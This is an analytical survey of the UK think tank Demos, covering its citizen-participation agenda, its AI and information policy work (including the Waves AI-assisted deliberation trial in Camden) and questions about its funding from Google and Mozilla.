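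The paper set out why, when and how ministers should involve citizens in national policy. It proposed making participation a normal part of departments' work, especially on complex problems. A department can treat a single citizens' assembly as an experiment and forget about it, but regular participation requires trained officials and some agreement about which decisions are suitable.

Much of the case rests on deliberation, in which a group of citizens hears evidence, weighs the options and gives a considered view. Ordinary polls record what people think before they have done this. Written consultations mostly attract people and organisations with a strong interest in the subject.

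Demos's work on inheritance tax shows why the difference can matter. Fewer than one death in twenty leads to a bill, but the tax is widely disliked, and politicians usually assume that reform would be too unpopular. Demos collected the facts about inheritance, studied public attitudes, and then tested which arguments and reforms people would accept. It concluded that opinion was more varied than politicians believed and left room for reform. It briefed ten Labour MPs, and a Treasury minister's team promised to "consider" its paper before the 2024 Budget. The government did change the tax, but Demos's work may not have been the reason, since a promise to consider a paper is a normal courtesy and the Treasury also needed the money.

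An obvious objection to working this way is that recruiting citizens and taking them through the evidence takes time, and a new government with a long list of promises may not want to wait. Demos answers that participation can reduce the risk of a policy failing and can "even speed it up if done at the right stage". This is plausible for planning, where a council that hears residents' concerns before choosing sites may face fewer disputes afterwards. It is less convincing when a minister has already announced the policy, because citizens can then only comment on details.

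It is harder to decide how much power a citizens' panel should have, because voters cannot remove it as they can a government. Demos deals with this by describing participation as a partnership in which politicians and citizens work on policy together. That protects the authority of elected ministers but leaves them free to ignore what citizens recommend, and people who have given up several weekends to take part may then trust politics less. The trustees recognised this danger in 2022, when they wrote that Demos needed to persuade politicians to share power "as well as just listening to people's insights".

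Demos's accounts also give a rough idea of what deliberation costs. In 2025 the Open Society Foundations gave Demos £120,000 for a programme of deliberation on immigration policy. That is very little compared with a department's budget, but regular use across government would cost many times as much, plus the cost of officials' time.

Demos also had a financial interest in the outcome. Its 2022 annual report describes a plan to design a participation service that would "open up new markets", and by the end of 2023 such work was one of its five sources of income. The Department of Health and Social Care later commissioned Demos to train more than 100 staff. This interest is a reason to want evidence from people who do not sell the service, but it does not make the argument wrong, and running these projects gave the authors practical knowledge that an academic might lack.

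### The response in Whitehall

Demos reported wide news coverage of the White Paper and longer comment pieces in the Financial Times and the Guardian. Within weeks of the election, it had briefed ministers and a group of civil servants, whose number it first put at more than 50 and a year later at more than 70. By the end of 2024, it had worked with the teams behind four of the government's five "missions", its main long-term goals, and had presented the work to over 350 senior health officials.

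These are quite good signs of access for a think tank of about 20 people, but they do not show that any minister made a different decision because of what citizens said.

The strongest claim is Mellor's statement in the annual report that the White Paper was "instrumental in helping to establish" the Participatory Methods Forum. The Cabinet Office set up the forum to promote this way of working across departments. Elsewhere, the report mentions only that the forum exists and that Demos sits on its steering group. The seat shows that officials valued Demos's advice, but not that they acted only because of the paper.

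Some of them already had experience of deliberation. According to mySociety's conference biography of Miriam Levin, she led the government's first deliberative democracy programme as a civil servant, before she joined Engage Britain. The White Paper therefore revived and extended an approach officials had already tried.

Demos acknowledged in the same report that participation had increased in most departments but was "still not mainstreamed", and that it still had to convince "the full political spectrum". That is a significant gap for a cross-party organisation, because a method that only one party supports may not survive a change of government. Demos decided to test its case on subjects where politicians find public opinion hardest to handle. The first was planning, in late 2024, with immigration and tax rises chosen to follow.

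## Demos on democracy, information and AI, up to 2026

While Demos was making the case for citizen participation, its technology team, then called the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM), moved from studying social media to studying AI. Demos dates the change to 2023, when the British government was preparing to host an international AI Safety Summit in November. Ellen Judson led the team until that autumn.

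### Open-source AI

Before the summit, Demos held a roundtable on open-source AI. Ian Hogarth of the government's AI Safety Institute and senior officials from the technology department attended. The developer of an open-source model publishes the model itself, so anyone can download, run and change it. This spreads the technology beyond a few large companies and lets outsiders examine it. But the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards.

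Curtis and the journalist James Ball wrote a paper on the question, *Open Sourcing the AI Revolution*. As its subtitle indicated, the paper aimed to frame the debate rather than settle it. Demos later wrote that the publication from the roundtable "helped set the agenda" for the summit, but the guest list shows only that officials were interested.

Elizabeth Seger took over CASM at the end of 2023. She came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. GovAI's *Elizabeth Seger* lists a study of the risks and benefits of open-sourcing highly capable models among her publications. In *Open Horizons*, a 2024 Demos paper, she examined what evidence developers should collect before deciding whether to release such a model.

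Demos's position then became firmer. In the 2024 annual report, Mellor wrote that the team had "started making the case" for open-source AI. A year later, Demos published *The Open Dividend*, which called for a national strategy on openness. According to Mozilla's approving summary (2025), Demos argued that Britain cannot outspend the United States or China on AI but can gain by making models, data, computing power and safety tools easier to share.

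Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, had already paid for two rounds of Demos's work on the subject. Seger was working on openness before she joined Demos, so the money need not have changed anyone's mind. But Mozilla had a stake in the conclusion and then promoted it, which is a good reason to read the opposing case too.

### AI in the 2024 election

At the end of 2023 Demos also began trying to persuade the political parties to sign a compact on how they would use AI in the next general election. Its accounts show £41,850 of spending on an "AI Election Pledge" over two years. Demos reported some progress, but the early election of July 2024 came before the parties had agreed.

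A compact could have stopped a party from faking a recording of its opponent, but not an anonymous account or a foreign government. *Synthetic Politics*, by Judson, Hannah Perry and four other researchers, dealt with the wider problem of AI-generated content and proposed two action plans for protecting elections. Alice Dawson and Ball wrote separately about AI in political communications.

### Demos Digital

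CASM became Demos Digital in 2024, led jointly by Seger and Perry. Seger was responsible for AI and digital policy across Demos, and Perry for work on how people get information. Two papers from that year show how far the team had moved from social media.

In *GB Cloud*, Seger and David Lawrence recommended that the government invest £1.5 billion in publicly owned cloud computing, meaning data centres whose processing power people use over the internet. Public services, British AI start-ups and researchers would use it. Public ownership would give them some protection from the prices and priorities of the large American cloud companies. But AI chips age quickly, so the government would have to keep paying to replace them.

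In *Tech that Liberates*, Sophia Knight, Seger and Ben Glover argued that AI in public services should support prevention, give front-line staff more freedom and help services work together. They were applying the Future Public Services Taskforce's argument to AI. A system that writes up a social worker's notes could leave more time for the family, but a council short of money could just as easily use the saved time to give each social worker more cases.

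Curtis has published much less on AI than her staff. Her paper with Ball was her only report on AI in 2023 and 2024. In her part of the 2024 annual report, she discussed AI mainly as an organisational matter, writing that the new name would help "better integrate our digital policy work" into the rest of Demos's work.

### The democratic emergency

Demos began a strategy review in early 2025. Staff and trustees held workshops, and the board recruited five new trustees, partly because Mellor's third term as chair was due to end in 2026. Demos described its emerging mission as upgrading democracy to mend the relationship between citizens and the state. It said it would stay cross-party and treat politics as its method but "never our cause".

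In *Upgrading democracy*, Curtis describes a global "democratic emergency" that also threatens British politics. She argues for winning back trust by rebuilding the relationship between state and citizen, and proposes six lines of inquiry for strengthening democratic institutions, the first being everyday democracy.

Mellor gives a similar diagnosis in the annual report, citing democratic backsliding abroad and, at home, polls showing falling trust, frustration with public services and the cost of living. These are different problems. Backsliding usually means that people in power weaken courts, elections or the press to stay there. Voters can be deeply dissatisfied without any of this happening, and in July 2024 British voters removed a government, which left office peacefully. Low trust may make backsliding easier later, so "emergency" works better as a warning about Britain than as a description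 of its current state.

Demos has also published a calmer version of the argument in *Work in Progress* (2026), a guest paper by Sir Geoff Mulgan, Demos' founding director, and Alex Fischer of the Australian Resilient Democracy Network. The paper uses more than 50 examples of democratic innovation from over 25 countries. They argue that democracy has not failed as an idea, but that many of its practices date from the nineteenth century. They also want deliberate investment in digital technology and AI to help democracies make better decisions.

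### Waves

Waves is Demos's attempt to build something of that kind. It grew partly out of research by Perry, Knight and four co-authors on the role of disinformation in local rows over low-traffic neighbourhoods, where councils close residential streets to through traffic. Mellor wrote that the work exposed a "democratic chasm" between communities and councils. At the end of 2024 Google's charitable arm gave Demos about €1 million (£850,000) to design a remedy.

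Waves addresses a problem of scale by combining a citizens' assembly with an online consultation. An assembly gives a few dozen people time to think but leaves out everyone else in the area. A consultation can reach thousands, but they rarely hear one another's views or have to weigh one aim against another. In Waves, a council puts an open question online to all its residents, and a smaller group, chosen to reflect the local population, then discusses the subject in depth. The organisers repeat the exchange between the two groups so that each stage can build on the last.

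According to mySociety's *Waves*, the process joins two existing discussion platforms, Remesh and PSi, to new open-source software from CASM Technology, a partner company with the same initials as Demos's old team. Councils do not have the staff time to read what residents write, group similar answers and pass the main points to the people deliberating, so AI is supposed to make this work manageable. The obvious risk is that the software's summary leaves out an unusual but important answer, such as a carer's description of a rare problem, which may be more useful to a council than a fiftieth request for shorter waiting times.

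Camden, in north London, was the first council to try it. Fitzrovia News' *Camden Council wants to use AI to help shape decisions* (2025) reported the plan that June. The trial, called "Who Cares?", ran in four online phases from 22 September 2025 to 11 March 2026. It covered adult social care, which helps older and disabled people with daily life. Residents aged 16 or over could take part whether or not they had used the service.

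Camden Council (2025) called the project Britain's largest ever trial in participatory democracy and expected thousands of residents to take part. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that the first phase drew over 1,200. That is a good response for a subject most people avoid until they need it, and far more people than any assembly could seat. But they were well under 1 per cent of the borough's population and had chosen to respond, which is why the smaller representative group matters. The 1,200 replies to a single question were also not a hard test of the AI, because a few members of staff could have read them all within days.

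New Local, a network of councils that helped design Waves, was open about another difficulty. The partners wanted a quick, cheap process that still gave people enough time to reflect, and they acknowledged that these aims are in tension. When a council cuts discussion time to save money, deliberation becomes more like a survey.

The MJ reported that South Staffordshire was next in line, with a trial to help prepare its local plan, the document that decides where building can take place. This should be a tougher test than Camden's, because almost everyone wants better care for their relatives, but a local plan puts new houses near some people and not others. The Google grant also covers the cost of inventing the process, so it would be better evidence that the process is affordable if a third council paid for it from its own budget.

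### Epistemic security

The other large project is about the information people have before they deliberate or vote. In the first half of 2025 the Quadrature Foundation gave Demos £900,000 for work on epistemic security, which is a society's ability to produce, share and recognise reliable information, including in a crisis. Demos said this project and Waves were the two biggest funded projects it had ever had. The money was to pay for a network of specialists with a newsletter, a map of Britain's news sources, and exercises to test how reliable information would be in an emergency.

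The programme made its first recommendations in *Epistemic Security 2029*. Demos (2025) wanted clearer responsibility within government, stronger regulation, support for domestic news, and better protection for elections and candidates, including limits on political advertising and a way to call out suspected foreign interference.

Seger and five co-authors explained in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026) why this matters most in emergencies. During a pandemic or an attack, a government needs many people to act quickly on the same information. Realistic fakes make false instructions easier to spread, and people who already distrust officials and journalists are less likely to believe the correction. Curtis had seen the practical side of this at the Red Cross in 2017, when the charity's work at Grenfell included managing public information.

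In October 2025 Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin wrote a guest report for Demos that connects this programme to the work on participation. CAMD's *Demos reports on framework for tackling* summarises their claim that democracy works only when people can see and trust the processes of verification, deliberation and accountability. On this view, there is not much use in a citizens' panel with bad information or in good information that politicians can safely ignore.

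The hard question is who decides what counts as reliable. Ministers objected to Cairncross's news institute on the grounds that government should not define public-interest news, and that objection applies equally to a government that takes charge of epistemic security. Demos's safer proposals avoid judging individual stories. Limits on political advertising apply to all parties, and exposing a foreign state's fake accounts means showing who runs them, not judging their opinions. *Fairer Feeds*, a later Demos paper, covers rules that make platforms give prominence to public-interest news. These rules are harder to defend because somebody must draw up the list of publishers, but they could help news reach the people Curtis calls the "unnewsed".

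### The agenda in 2026

By autumn 2026 Demos had arranged its work under four headings. A Demos job advertisement from that October, *Associate Director (Digital Policy)*, describes technology and AI as "shaping each" of them.

| Heading in 2026 | Heading in 2024 | An example of Demos's work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Democracy | Collaborative Democracy | Waves |
| Public Service Reform | Public Service Reform | *Tech that Liberates* |
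| The Citizen Economy | Citizen Economy | Andrew O'Brien's 2024 study of AI in accounting |
| Resilient Information Ecosystems | Trusted Technology | *Electoral Hallucinations*, on chatbots and elections |

The main change, shown in the last row, is that information has replaced technology as a heading. Demos Digital runs that area, and in the year to October 2026 it published papers on the BBC, on AI in information warfare and on the Representation of the People Bill, which deals with elections. It also gave parliamentary committees evidence on the BBC and the bill.

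Everyday Democracy means making participation a routine part of government and public services, so it carries on from the Citizens' White Paper. In September 2026 Demos published *Your Voice on Immigration*, a report on a public deliberation about work-related immigration that it had carried out for the Commons Home Affairs Committee. The committee's members come from several parties, so the project also suited Demos's cross-party aims.

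Demos' work on public service reform was less settled. Another job advertisement, *Associate Director, Public Service Reform*, invited applicants to build a new team and design the next phase of the work around devolution in England, digital change and AI. Over the summer Demos published a series of essays on a "new deal" between citizen and state, aimed at what it called the new government. In November Jess Sargeant, the director of policy, praised the head of the civil service for wanting to use AI to make public services "more human", but thought the plans needed to involve citizens more.

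Curtis appears to still be chief executive as of December 2026. The latest annual report, which records board meetings up to September 2025, lists her in that role. The advertisements and statements from autumn 2026 name Sargeant as director of policy and Perry as director of Demos Digital, and mention no change in leadership.

### The doom loop and voting reform

Curtis presented the argument to a wider audience in a Guardian article in June 2026. She contrasted a "doom loop" with a "hope loop" and called for proportional representation, compulsory voting and wider participation. Levin's *How to reverse the democratic doom loop* uses the same two terms and presents Everyday Democracy as a "new operating model" for relations between citizens and the state. Levin opens with a scene in a community centre in North Tyneside, where she faces 30 sceptical people who have come to talk about immigration.

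In a doom loop, distrust makes it harder to govern, and the resulting failures cause more distrust. This account is plausible, but it does not show where to break the loop. Governments might regain trust by involving people, or simply by cutting hospital waiting lists, and a study of people who volunteer for a deliberation cannot show which would work.

The case for changing the voting system starts from the 2024 election. Klemperer (2025), in *Compulsory voting can save British democracy*, points out that Labour won its huge majority with 34 per cent of the vote, and that a year later Labour and the Conservatives together were polling below 50 per cent. Proportional representation would bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of votes, so fewer people would feel that their vote had been wasted.

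Proportional representation would probably also make coalitions normal, and coalition parties drop promises in private negotiations. Nick Clegg's Liberal Democrats lost much of their support after abandoning their pledge on tuition fees in 2010. Supporters can reply that bargaining between parties is more honest than a large majority built on a third of the vote. But if broken promises help drive the doom loop, proportional representation could make it worse in some ways while slowing it in others.

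Compulsory voting has a more predictable effect. IPPR's *Make voting compulsory as first step to new ‘democratic citizenship’* proposes fining non-voters £10 and letting people choose "none of the above". IPPR notes that Australian turnout has fallen below 90 per cent only once since the country adopted a similar system in 1924. Parties would have a stronger reason to care about poorer and younger people, who are now less likely to vote.

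Fining people for not voting can raise turnout, but it cannot make them trust the candidates. openDemocracy's *Yes, the UK needs compulsory voting* supports the measure but argues that it would achieve little on its own, because people would be voting under a system they rightly distrust. Australia's experience, after a century of compulsory voting, suggests the same. Grattan Institute's *For the people* (2026) describes the country as one of the world's leading democracies but warns Australians not to take their democracy for granted.

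The three reforms are therefore stronger together, but they carry different risks for Demos. Politicians of any party can use a citizens' panel, whereas proportional representation usually gives smaller parties more seats at the expense of the largest. A think tank that campaigns for it will find it harder to persuade the largest parties that it is cross-party.

### Google's money

Google's grant for Waves equals almost half of Demos's 2024 income, although Demos is spending it over more than a year. Google also helped pay for the 2023 event network on the internet. Google sells AI and cloud computing, and much of the regulation Demos writes about would affect its business.

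Demos names Google as the funder and states the size of the grant, but its accounts group income by type of funder and do not list what each funder gave.

| Type of funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial organisations | £709,214 (51%) | £795,337 (45%) |
| Charities and foundations | £442,725 (32%) | £691,390 (39%) |
| Organisations outside the UK | £198,883 (14%) | £158,095 (9%) |
| All others | £38,953 (3%) | £135,653 (8%) |

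Companies were still the largest group in 2024, but their share had fallen as Curtis turned to foundations for funding. A grant from Google's charitable arm could fit any of the first three rows, so these categories will not show how much Demos depends on Google once they include funding for Waves. Outside transparency ratings, which grade think tanks on how fully they disclose their funders, would be a useful check, but they cannot show whether a funder influenced what a think tank wrote.

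The publications are better evidence on that point, and they don't look like the work of an organisation afraid to annoy Google. Seger and Lawrence proposed publicly owned cloud computing, which would compete with a service Google sells, after Google had begun funding Demos but before the Waves grant. *Fairer Feeds*, on rules for how platforms display news, came out while Demos was running Waves. Demos has also published an essay by the writer Phil Tinline criticising big tech.

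Funders could still influence Demos through the choice of projects. Google paid Demos to find out whether AI can help democracy, a fair question but a flattering one for a company that sells AI. Money for Demos's research into whether a few technology companies have too much power came instead from Mozilla, which competes with Google in web browsers.
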